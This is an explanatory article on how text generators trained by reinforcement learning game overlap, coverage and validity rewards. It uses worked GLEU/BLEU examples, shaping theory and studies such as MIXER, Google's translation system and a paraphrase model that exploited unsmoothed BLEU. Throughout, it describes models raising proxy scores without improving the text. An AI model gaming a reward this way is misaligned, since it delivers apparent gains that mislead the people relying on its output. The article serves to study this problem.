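# How text generators trained by reinforcement learning game BLEU-style, coverage and validity rewards

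## Training a text generator on a score

A text generator is a computer model that writes text, such as a translation, a summary, a photo caption or an answer to a question. Such models first learn by imitating text that people wrote. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have often added a second stage, called reinforcement learning. In this stage the model writes text, a program gives that text a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring text more likely.

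The designers' true objective is usually text that a careful human reader would call good. People can't carefully read millions of training samples, so the designers reward something a computer can calculate, such as how many words the output shares with a human translation, how many of the required facts it mentions, or whether the program code in it runs. Such a score is called a proxy reward. A model can often raise its proxy reward through some pattern that leaves the text no better or makes it worse. This is called gaming, or reward hacking in many papers.

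### Learning from references

Text generators of the kind at issue write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given an input $x$ (say, a German sentence) and whatever it has written so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It picks one, appends it, and repeats until it picks a special end marker. The probability of a whole output $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is therefore a product:

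$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before position $t$. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) describes the same process in reinforcement learning terms. The model is a policy, its state is the input plus the text so far, and its action is the next token.

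In ordinary training each input comes with a reference $y^*$, a text that a person usually wrote. Maximum-likelihood training raises

$$\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid y^*_{<t}, x),$$

which means that the model gets the reference up to some point and training makes the reference's next token more probable. This is cheap and it works well. In 2015 four researchers at Facebook set out two complaints about it, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*.

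One complaint was that the model always continues from the reference's words during training but has to continue from its own in use. If it picks an odd third word, it is in a position that training never prepared it for, so the fourth word is more likely to be wrong too, and the errors accumulate. Ranzato and colleagues named this exposure bias. An earlier method, Data as Demonstrator, partly addresses it by feeding the model some of its own words during training. But the method keeps the reference's word at each position as the target, even when that word no longer fits. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk", the method teaches it to write "walk" a second time.

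The other complaint was that researchers trained systems to predict single words but compared them by automatic scores of the finished text, such as BLEU for translation. The usual training procedure cannot optimize BLEU directly. It computes how the objective would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves all the parameters in the direction of improvement. BLEU counts the words in a finished text that match a reference translation. A small change to a parameter either leaves the text and its count the same or swaps one word for another and makes the count jump, so the procedure has no slope to follow.

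### From a score to an update

Reinforcement learning gets round this by maximising the average score over everything the model might write:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(y, y^*)\big] = \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y, y^*)$$

The sum runs over all possible outputs, and $r(y, y^*)$ is the score of output $y$ against the reference. The parameters enter only through the probabilities. Those change smoothly, so $J$ has a slope even where $r$ has none. An algorithm from 1992 called REINFORCE estimates that slope from samples:

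$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\Big[\big(r(y, y^*) - b\big) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\Big]$$

The model writes an output, and the training algorithm scores it and subtracts a baseline $b$, roughly the score the model usually gets on such an input. If the result is positive, the update makes every token of that output more probable at its position, and if it is negative, less probable. Ranzato and colleagues point out that this is almost the maximum-likelihood update, except that it uses the model's own words instead of the reference's, and the baseline-adjusted score sets the update's size and direction. The baseline makes the update less noisy without changing its average. Ranzato and colleagues predicted the baseline with a small regression on the network's internal state, whereas *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster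 and colleagues, 2016) used the mean score of 15 sampled translations.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a related method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of outputs for one prompt and gives each the advantage $(r_i - \text{mean}) / \text{standard deviation}$, where $r_i$ is the output's reward and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the group's rewards. Training makes outputs that score above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. Because the group's mean serves as the baseline, GRPO doesn't need a separate model to predict one.

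Any program that returns a number can supply $r$ in these formulas, which made the method attractive to people who wanted to raise a particular metric. In the basic version, one number scores the whole output, so a harmful word in a high-scoring sentence becomes more probable along with the words around it. Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to make the feedback more specific, and one form of it, potential-based shaping, does so without changing which policy is best.

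REINFORCE needs to start from a decent model. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{40}$ different ten-word sentences, and an untrained model sampling among them will almost never produce one worth reinforcing. Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time. Their method, MIXER, starts with maximum-likelihood training, which on one of their datasets reduces the model's effective number of choices at each step from about 10,000 words to about 50. MIXER then uses REINFORCE to train the last two or three words of each sentence, and extends it a few words at a time until it covers the whole sentence. Supervised training before reinforcement learning is called a warm start. Pang and colleagues also begin every run with a warm start, and add a KL penalty that grows as the model moves away from the starting model.

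MIXER improved the scores it was designed to raise. ROUGE-2 on headline writing rose from 13.01 to 16.22, and BLEU on translation between German and English rose from 17.74 to 20.73. How much these gains are worth depends on what the scores measure.

### BLEU, GLEU and ROUGE

All three scores compare n-grams, runs of $n$ consecutive words. "The cat sat" contains three 1-grams, two 2-grams and one 3-gram.

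BLEU dates from 2002 and comes from a group at IBM. Its premise, as Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, put it, is that a machine translation is better the closer it comes to a professional human one. The main ingredient is precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(\text{count of } g \text{ in output},\ \text{count of } g \text{ in reference}\big)}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in output}}$$

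The minimum in the numerator is the "clipping". Without it, the output "the the the the the the" would score a perfect 6/6 on single words against the reference "the cat sat on the mat". The reference contains "the" only twice, so clipping cuts this to 2/6. (Where there are several references, the limit is the highest count in any one of them.) Precision alone has another hole, since a very short output made of safe words can have nothing wrong in it. BLEU therefore multiplies by a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the output length $c$ and the reference length $\ell$:

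$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \min\big(1,\ e^{\,1 - \ell/c}\big)$$

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU with gaming in mind. They say explicitly that clipping counters "cheating" by repeating a phrase from the reference. They closed the loopholes they could foresee, thirteen years before researchers at Facebook trained a neural network to maximize the score.

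There was also good evidence that BLEU measured translation quality. On 50 Chinese sentences, each translated into English by three machine systems and two people, BLEU correlated at 0.99 with the ratings of native English speakers and at 0.96 with those of bilingual judges. But the test covered only five translators of widely varying quality, and ranking them is a different task from guiding a search for text that scores well.

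BLEU pools its counts over a whole test set, and on single sentences it behaves badly. If no run of four words matches, $p_4$ is zero and the entire product is zero. "A cat was on the mat" gets a BLEU of 0 against "the cat sat on the mat". Reinforcement learning needs a score for each sentence, so Wu and colleagues devised a substitute, GLEU. It lumps together all n-grams of length 1 to 4 and takes the smaller of two ratios:

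$$\text{GLEU} = \min\left(\frac{\text{matching } n\text{-grams}}{n\text{-grams in output}},\ \frac{\text{matching } n\text{-grams}}{n\text{-grams in reference}}\right)$$

The left-hand ratio is precision and the right-hand ratio is recall, the share of the reference that appears in the output. Too short an output lowers recall and too long an output lowers precision, so GLEU needs no brevity penalty. "A cat was on the mat" now scores 7/18, or 0.39. Wu and colleagues found that GLEU correlates quite well with BLEU over a whole corpus.

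ROUGE is the usual family of scores for summaries. It began as a recall measure, on the reasoning that a summary should contain what the reference summary contains:

$$\text{ROUGE-}n = \frac{\text{matching } n\text{-grams}}{n\text{-grams in reference}}$$

ROUGE-2 counts 2-grams. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Extra words cannot lower recall, so many papers report a version that averages recall with precision.

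A small example shows how these scores treat meaning. The reference "the cat sat on the mat" has six words, which give 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 18 n-grams of length 1 to 4. Of three possible outputs, "the cat sat on a mat" is faithful, "the cat sat on the dog" is wrong, and "the cat sat on the" stops before the end.

| Output | Matching n-grams | GLEU | BLEU | ROUGE-2 (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cat sat on a mat | 11 of 18 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
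| the cat sat on the dog | 14 of 18 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| the cat sat on the | 14 of 14 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The unfinished sentence has perfect precision, so its GLEU equals its recall, 14/18. The faithful output ranks last on all three scores, and the fragment ranks first on BLEU. These rankings result from the positions of the wrong words. The word "a" is inside the sentence, where it belongs to seven different n-grams and stops all of them from matching, while "dog" is at the end and belongs to only four. The penalty for a wrong word depends on how many n-grams contain it, regardless of the word's meaning.

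Suppose a model writes these three outputs for one prompt and trains on GLEU. Their mean score is 13/18, about 0.72. The faithful sentence scores below the mean, so REINFORCE with that mean as its baseline makes it less likely and the other two more likely. GRPO does the same more strongly because it divides by the standard deviation, which turns the 0.17 gap between the faithful sentence and the others into advantages of about −1.41 for the faithful sentence and +0.71 for each of the others.

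This example is one sentence with one reference, and many such accidents cancel out over thousands of sentences, but systematic effects remain. If a wrong or missing last word lowers the score only a little in every sentence, every update shifts the model slightly in the same direction, and the model can learn from it.

### Overlap, coverage and validity

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that evaluation metrics and rewards do the same job, since both score a text as a stand-in for human judgement. In the 2010s, researchers used their metrics as rewards more or less unchanged. These proxies fall into three kinds, and each leaves out different things.

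Overlap rewards, such as BLEU, GLEU and ROUGE, measure how closely a text's wording resembles that of a reference. A bad translation that uses nearly the same words as the reference therefore scores higher than a good one that uses different words. According to Gehrmann's summary of the early work, models trained on such scores drifted into disfluent text that scored well. Researchers responded in part by building learned scorers, which are models trained on human judgements of text.

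Coverage bonuses reward a generator for mentioning required keywords, facts from a table, or parts of the source. They address a real failing. Wu and colleagues list the tendency to leave part of the source sentence untranslated as one of three inherent weaknesses of the neural translation systems of their day. But the output "cat mat" earns the full bonus for mentioning "cat" and "mat". Recall-based ROUGE is much like a coverage bonus whose required items are all the n-grams in the reference.

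Validity constraints check the output against formal rules, such as whether a database query parses, whether a Sudoku grid repeats a digit, or whether an answer is in the requested format. These checks are exact, unlike overlap scores, but an output can pass them without being useful. For example, `SELECT 1` is a valid query in most versions of SQL, but it almost never answers the user's question.

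Rules of this type are widely used to train reasoning models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover later systems, describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on only two rule-based rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for following the prescribed format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that rules were chosen because rewards assigned by a model become easier to exploit as training goes on. This is a fair argument for rules over learned scorers when a rule can verify the answer, but it does not apply to a fixed rule like BLEU, which measures resemblance to a reference text rather than correctness.

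### When the score and the quality part ways

Goodhart's law, which originated in a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart on British monetary policy, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law is a useful warning, but it doesn't predict which measures will fail, or when.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made part of it exact. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the average reward of a policy $\pi$ under the proxy and $J_2(\pi)$ for its average under the true objective. The two rewards form a hackable pair if, among the policies under consideration, there are two, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

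$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair of rewards is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone beats cleaning the bedroom and kitchen by 1 to 0 on the proxy but loses by 1 to 2 on the true reward. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible as long as the robot follows a fixed plan for which rooms to clean. A proxy can therefore omit something and still be safe if what it omits never outweighs what it counts.

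When every policy is allowed, including those that act at random, as a text generator does when it samples its words, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. BLEU is not constant, and it does not rank texts exactly as careful readers do, so it is hackable in this sense. So is practically every other automatic score, which limits how informative the label is. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict, and that hackability is far from a guarantee that hacking will happen. It means that some change in policy would raise the score while lowering the true reward, but experiments are needed to find out whether training makes that change.

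The MIXER experiments contain an instance of the definition, with BLEU standing in for the true objective. On headlines, the model trained by maximum likelihood ($\pi$) had a BLEU of 8.16. Reinforcement learning on ROUGE-2 produced a model ($\pi'$) that scored more than three points higher on ROUGE-2, but its BLEU fell to 5.80. Ranzato and colleagues concluded that one should train on whatever metric the test uses, though the drop in BLEU might concern a reader who cares more about the headlines than the metrics.

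When a proxy score rises, quality may rise, stay flat or fall. Pang and colleagues note that the usual definition of reward gaming covers both flat and falling quality, but the two differ in practice. If quality stays flat, the training has wasted computing time and the results table reports a gain that no one reading the generated text would notice. If it falls, the model was better before reinforcement learning began. Flat quality is also harder to establish, because a small panel of raters will miss a small change in either direction. It can occur even with a proxy that is unhackable by the definition of Skalse and colleagues, which rules out only cases where the proxy rises while quality falls.

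*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues that covers only the third outcome. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true objective on the outputs of a baseline policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse than the baseline on the true objective. For a text generator, the natural baseline is the warm-started model.

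The proxy's curve looks the same whether the text gets better, stays equally good or gets worse. Telling these cases apart takes a held-out evaluator, which is a person or a scorer that judges the text and played no part in the reward. It also matters when in training the text is evaluated. Skalse and colleagues describe runs, mostly from game-playing, in which true reward rose with the proxy for a while and then collapsed as the proxy kept rising. Ranzato and colleagues reported BLEU, ROUGE and a handful of sample outputs but no human ratings, so their gains of one to three points are compatible with all three cases.

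## Step-by-step rewards from partial BLEU scores

MIXER gave each translation a single score after its last word. In *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016) trained translation systems on BLEU with two additions to REINFORCE. They rewarded each token, using the BLEU score of the unfinished translation, and added a second network to predict how much reward was still to come.

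If a 30-word translation gets a single score, the model receives one piece of feedback for 30 choices. It can still learn which words are better, since good words tend to appear in higher-scoring sentences than bad ones, but this takes many samples. Bahdanau and colleagues call a single final score a very sparse training signal.

### Paying for each word

Their fix was to score every prefix of the output against the full reference, as if the prefix were the whole translation. Each token then earns the difference it makes:

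$$d_t = r(y_{\le t}, y^*) - r(y_{<t}, y^*)$$

Here $y_{\le t}$ is the first $t$ tokens of the output. In the sum over a whole sentence, every intermediate score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t = r(y, y^*) - r(\text{empty}, y^*) = r(y, y^*)$$

An empty translation scores 0, so the model earns the same total as before, in instalments.

GLEU is easier to work by hand than BLEU. Against the reference "the cat sat on the mat", the prefixes of a perfect copy score 1/18, 3/18, 6/18, 10/18, 14/18 and 18/18. The payments are the gaps between these scores. In eighteenths, three outputs earn the following:

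| Output | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Word 5 | Word 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cat sat on the mat | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| the cat sat on a mat | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| the cat sat on the dog | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 14 |

After "the cat sat on", the word "a" earns nothing, while "the" would have earned 4/18, so the feedback comes at the first word that differs from the reference. The feedback is still imprecise, because "mat" is the right word in both sentences but earns 4/18 after "the" and only 1/18 after "a", where the longer n-grams ending in "mat" also contain "a". The step rewards add up to the same GLEU scores as before, so the sentence about the dog still scores higher than the faithful one.

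Bahdanau and colleagues started every n-gram count in BLEU at 1 instead of 0, which avoids zero scores on single sentences. They then multiplied the score by the length of the reference. BLEU's brevity penalty shifts most of the reward to later words. If the reference has six words, a correct first word has a brevity penalty of $e^{1-6/1}$, or 0.007, so it receives less than 1% of the total reward. In a flawless 20-word translation, the first ten words receive 37%.

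### Bonuses that cancel and bonuses that don't

Intermediate rewards can change which behaviour is best. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles near its starting point. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrate the problem with a numerical example. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. A step forward therefore gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so a rider who goes back and forth gains 1 per round trip and can eventually accumulate more than 100. If each step back also subtracts 3, the round trip loses 2, as it would without bonuses.

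Partial scores would cause a related problem if negative rewards counted as zero, because the model could then pad a finished translation without penalty. In "The cat sat on the mat mat", the second "mat" normally receives a reward of −0.18, because only 18 of the sentence's 22 n-grams match and its GLEU falls from 1 to 0.82. A bonus for mentioning a required word has a similar weakness if the model can collect it twice.

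Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Let $\Phi$, the potential, be any function that assigns a number to each state. A step from state $s$ to state $s'$ earns its usual reward plus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The theorem is that a policy is optimal with this bonus exactly when it is optimal without it. Text generation normally uses $\gamma = 1$, which brings in two further conditions. Every run must end in a state that gives no more rewards, and the potential of that end state must be 0. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, any other change to the reward may lead to a suboptimal policy, unless one knows more about the decision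 problem.

A cap on output length ensures that every text ends. To meet the other condition, Bahdanau and colleagues set the potential to the prefix's score while the translation is unfinished and to 0 once it is complete. The last token therefore earns the full score minus the previous prefix's score, which is the last difference in their formula.

For texts of finite length the proof is short, and Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives it for any task that ends. Let $s_0$ be the state before the first token and $s_T$ the state after the last. With $\gamma = 1$, the total reward for output $y$ is

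$$r(y, y^*) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})\big) = r(y, y^*) + \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) = r(y, y^*) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The middle terms cancel, and $\Phi(s_T)$ is 0. The state $s_0$ is the input before the model has written anything, so $\Phi(s_0)$ does not depend on what the model writes. Shaping therefore shifts the score of every possible output, and the average score of every policy, by the same amount.

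Grześ also shows what goes wrong if the end potential isn't 0. One ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. If the starting potential is 0 and there is no discounting, the shaped totals are 110 and 1,000, so the learner picks the ending with no reward. A text generator would have this problem if its potential were the number of required words mentioned so far and wasn't reset to 0 at the end. The total would then include that number, and the model would be training on BLEU plus coverage.

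The proof shows that shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, while the theorem covers only the best one. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, any change of policy that raises BLEU and lowers true quality still does both after shaping. A translation that games BLEU still outscores one that doesn't by the same amount.

Shaping can change the speed and route of training. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that, for several algorithms, a learner given shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no shaping rewards but starts with the potential added to its estimates of future reward. If this head start speeds up training, the model may also start exploiting the metric's flaws sooner.

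The guarantee concerns which policy is best, but training may not find that policy. Bahrpeyma's *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the classical result assumes a potential that stays fixed during training. The review also examines when the guarantee holds in modern systems, including those whose critics learn partly from their own predictions, as the critic in Bahdanau and colleagues' translation system did.

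### The critic

The critic is a second network alongside the translation model, which Bahdanau and colleagues call the actor. At each position, the critic estimates, for every word in the vocabulary, how much reward the actor would go on to collect if it wrote that word next. Training then raises the probability of words with high estimates and lowers that of words with low estimates. REINFORCE, by contrast, uses feedback only on the words it sampled. The critic takes the reference translation as input, which is acceptable because the system needs the critic only during training.

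Bahdanau and colleagues train the critic by comparing its estimate at each step with a target, which is the reward for the current word plus the critic's own average estimate for the next word. Step-by-step rewards help most here, because with a single final score, every target except the last would consist entirely of the critic's own predictions.

A critic that predicts BLEU well will pass on BLEU's preference for the reference's wording. In one of the paper's examples, the reference translation of a German sentence is "and there's one I want to talk about", and the actor wrote "one of them i want to tell you about here". Where the actor wrote "tell", the critic's highest estimate was 3.7, for "talk". "Tell" was not among the critic's top three words, although it is a good translation of the German verb, *erzählen*.

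The critic also sometimes gave very high estimates to words that the actor almost never produced, which misdirected the actor's updates. Bahdanau and colleagues added a penalty that pulls the critic's estimates at each step towards their mean. Without it, the best BLEU on held-out German–English sentences was 20.55 instead of 23.16. Because the actor trains on a prediction of BLEU, errors in that prediction can lower both its BLEU and the quality of its text, and the shaping theorem does not protect against them.

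### How much shaping helped

The first translation experiment used about 153,000 German–English sentence pairs. When the system chose the most likely word at each step, actor-critic training scored 21.66 BLEU, against 19.33 for maximum-likelihood training. REINFORCE with the critic's estimates as its baseline scored higher, at 22.24. On a much larger English–French dataset, combining actor-critic training with maximum likelihood raised BLEU from 29.33 to 30.85. The gain shrank to 0.4 points when the system used beam search, which keeps several candidate translations at once.

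Shaping contributed a modest part of this. Bahdanau and colleagues trained the German–English system for ten passes through the data with and without shaping, and the best validation BLEU was 23.16 with it and 22.61 without. Some of the scores were still rising at the end, so the half-point gap may partly reflect how fast the systems learned. All the translation results are in BLEU, the score the systems trained on, and no human raters assessed whether the translations got better.

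A later comparison found almost no effect. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, used stronger models and far more data, with about 4.5 million sentence pairs for English–German and 24 million for the Chinese tasks. (This is a different group from the one that devised GLEU.) They trained with REINFORCE, without a critic of this kind, and used the same smoothed BLEU as Bahdanau and colleagues. Each BLEU score is an average over at least five runs:

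| Training | English–German | English–Chinese | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood only | 27.02 | 34.12 | 24.29 |
| REINFORCE, one final score | 27.22 | 34.46 | 24.70 |
| REINFORCE, payment per token | 27.23 | 34.47 | 24.72 |

Rewarding each token added 0.01 to 0.02 BLEU, which is negligible even compared with the small gains from reinforcement learning itself. The method of generating training samples mattered more, as sampling words at random from the model's own distribution beat beam search by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 BLEU. A learned baseline changed the scores by at most 0.04.

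It makes sense that shaping and the baseline both failed to help, because in REINFORCE they do nearly the same job. Hao, Liu and Mou (2022), in *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation*, prove the cancellation for text generators and point out that the leftover term acts as a baseline. With per-token payments, the update for token $t$ uses the reward from that token onwards:

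$$\sum_{k=t}^{T} d_k = r(y, y^*) - r(y_{<t}, y^*)$$

The subtracted part depends only on the text before token $t$, so it can only reduce noise, like $b$ in the REINFORCE formula. Wu, Tian and colleagues suspect there was little noise to remove, because a well-trained model puts most of its probability on a narrow range of translations. Bahdanau and colleagues also trained a critic, which may be why shaping helped them more.

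### Ranking unfinished texts

In *Learning to Rank Generation with Pairwise Partial Rewards*, Lee, Lee and Hwang (2023) attribute the problem with rewarding each word by its marginal gain in partial BLEU to the potential used to calculate that gain. The BLEU of an unfinished sentence measures what the sentence has matched so far, which is a poor guide to how good the next word is.

The ideal potential of a state is the highest total still reachable from it. A perfect GLEU score is still possible after "the cat sat on", but no continuation of "the cat sat on a" can score above 11/18. With the ideal potential, the reward would be −7/18 for "a" and 0 for "mat", so the whole loss would fall on the word that caused it, whereas partial GLEU split the loss between the two words. Even the ideal potential would penalize "a" heavily, because GLEU does.

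Finding the best reachable score for a real sentence would mean searching an enormous number of continuations, so Lee and colleagues estimate it from samples. The model writes up to 32 versions of an output, and the method arranges them in a tree where versions share a branch until their words differ. The value of a prefix is the highest score among the versions that start with it. Where the tree branches, training pushes the probability of the word leading to the best version above that of each alternative by a fixed margin. The theorem of Ng and colleagues doesn't apply because the method ranks next words and adds no potential-based bonus.

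The main task was paraphrasing. The reward combined a neural measure of similarity in meaning with a penalty for BLEU overlap with the input, since a paraphrase should use different words. When the trained models picked the most likely word at each step, they scored about 95 to 97 out of 100 on two datasets, while the reference paraphrases in those datasets scored only 79 and 74.

A model that outscores human references by this much is probably exploiting a flaw in the metric, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that theirs did. Without smoothing, BLEU is zero when no four-word sequence matches, so a model can copy up to three words at a time from the input without penalty. Given "An office cubicle with four different types of computers", the model wrote "An office cubicle containing 4 different types computers". It kept the first three words, replaced "with" and "four", and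 dropped the "of" that the sentence needed.

Annotators still preferred the method to its rivals. In side-by-side comparisons, they chose its paraphrases over a maximum-likelihood model's in 58% of cases and made the opposite choice in 12%. Some of the maximum-likelihood models had a crude fault, with one repeating its input word for word 39% of the time on one dataset. The method's lead over BRIO, which ranks only complete outputs, was much smaller, at 24% to 18%. The annotators did not compare the models' paraphrases with the human references, so there is no evidence that the models' much higher scores on the metric mean their paraphrases are better than the references.

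### Overlap with a worked solution

Overlap scores have also returned as rewards for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The usual reward for a mathematics problem is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so an attempt that goes wrong in the last line scores the same as nonsense. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LambdaPO*, try to separate such attempts by comparing the model's reasoning with a worked solution. The total reward is

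$$R(y) = R_{\text{acc}} + \lambda R_{\text{fmt}} + \beta R_{\text{sem}},$$

where $R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 or 0 for the answer, $R_{\text{fmt}}$ scores the format, and $R_{\text{sem}}$ is ROUGE-L in the version that combines precision and recall.

Yuan and colleagues call this reward dense, which it is in the sense that it can take many values, while correctness takes only two. The model receives it once, after the response is complete, combined with the other two terms into a single number. Individual steps and tokens are not rewarded separately, so a sound first half and a mistaken second half receive the same feedback.

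The overlap term doesn't cancel either, so it changes which response earns the most. Of two correct and equally well-formatted responses, the one worded more like the worked solution earns more. If $\beta$ is below 1, overlap alone can't make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one. But Yuan and colleagues compare responses in groups of eight, and when all eight are wrong and equally well formatted, only overlap separates their rewards. The term is meant for this situation, but this is also when a model gains most from imitating the solution's phrasing.

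Response length also limits the reward. If the worked solution has $m$ tokens and the response has $n$, this version of ROUGE-L can't exceed $2m/(m+n)$. For a 500-token solution, the maximum is 0.22 for a 4,000-token response and 0.12 for an 8,000-token one, so a long-winded model can raise its reward by writing less. In the paper's sample problem, the model trained with LambdaPO solved a geometry question in about 4,000 tokens, while the one trained with GRPO used about 8,000 without reaching an answer. Yuan and colleagues attribute this difference to their main proposal, a way of comparing each response with every other in its group, but the overlap reward may also have contributed.

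Yuan and colleagues tested the overlap reward separately only on AIME, an American mathematics competition, where adding it raised accuracy. This is useful evidence about final answers, because the problems have known answers and overlap does not affect the marking. The paper reports no test for gaming, such as a check on whether the models raised their overlap by borrowing stock phrases from solutions, and no human judgement of whether the reasoning itself improved.

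## Translation systems trained on sentence-level BLEU

Attempts to train neural translation systems on BLEU began with MIXER in 2015. Ranzato and colleagues trained it on subtitles of TED talks, and it scored three BLEU points higher than a model trained on likelihood alone. In the same experiment, Data as Demonstrator, which feeds the model some of its own words during training, scored only 0.6 points less than MIXER without training on BLEU. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore did not require a BLEU reward.

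The experiment did not show whether the higher BLEU scores meant better translations, or how much of the increase came from the reward. Google's researchers tested the first question a year later, when they built a neural system to replace the phrase-based one behind Google Translate.

### Google's recipe

Wu and colleagues worked with far more data than Ranzato's group, 36 million sentence pairs for English–French and 5 million for English–German. They first trained by maximum likelihood until the model stopped improving, which took about six days on 96 graphics processors for English–French. Then they switched to a mixed objective:

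$$O_{\text{mixed}} = O_{\text{RL}} + 0.017 \cdot O_{\text{ML}}$$

$O_{\text{RL}}$ is the expected GLEU, a single-sentence substitute for BLEU, of the model's own translations. $O_{\text{ML}}$ is the log-probability of the reference translation. The baseline was the average GLEU of 15 sampled translations. Training continued until BLEU on a development set stopped rising, which took another three days for English–French.

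Wu and colleagues kept the likelihood term to stabilise training. Its weight of 0.017 was small but not negligible, because GLEU lies between 0 and 1, while the log-probability of a reference is summed over all its tokens. The English–French model reached an average log-probability of about −1.46 per token on the development set. At that average, a 30-token reference has a log-probability of about −44, which becomes −0.74 when multiplied by 0.017. The likelihood term therefore still penalised the model for drifting far from the references.

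On the English–French test set, reinforcement learning raised BLEU from 38.95 to 39.92, averaged over eight models. On English–German it lowered BLEU slightly, from 24.67 to 24.60, although BLEU on the development set had risen by about 0.4. The development set tends to overstate gains because it was used to decide when to stop training.

Part of the French gain could also be had by tuning the search procedure, without reinforcement learning. Google's system finds translations by beam search, to which Wu and colleagues had added two adjustable corrections, one for length and one that favours covering the whole source sentence. With neither correction, reinforcement learning raised development-set BLEU from 30.3 to 32.0. With both corrections tuned, the best scores were 31.4 without reinforcement learning and 32.2 with it, so the advantage shrank from 1.7 points to 0.8. Wu and colleagues attribute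 this to the model having already learned not to skip or add material, since either lowers GLEU. If they are right, the reward did teach the model something useful, but tuning the two corrections could provide about half of the same benefit.

### Higher BLEU, same ratings

Wu and colleagues used ensembles for the human evaluation, each combining the predictions of eight models. Raters fluent in both languages saw 500 English sentences, each with four French translations side by side. They scored each translation from 0 to 6, where 0 means it is complete nonsense, 4 means it keeps most of the meaning but may have grammar mistakes, and 6 means it is perfect.

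| Translation | BLEU | Average human score |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human reference | – | 4.82 |

BLEU rose by 0.81, while the human score fell by 0.02, which is too little to be meaningful. The ratings gave no evidence that training had improved or damaged the translations. The final system was still far better than the phrase-based one.

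Wu and colleagues list three possible reasons why human ratings did not improve. The sample of 500 sentences was small, and a gain of 0.81 BLEU may be too slight for raters to notice. BLEU may also not match translation quality as people perceive it, which is the only one of the three reasons that would count against using BLEU as a reward.

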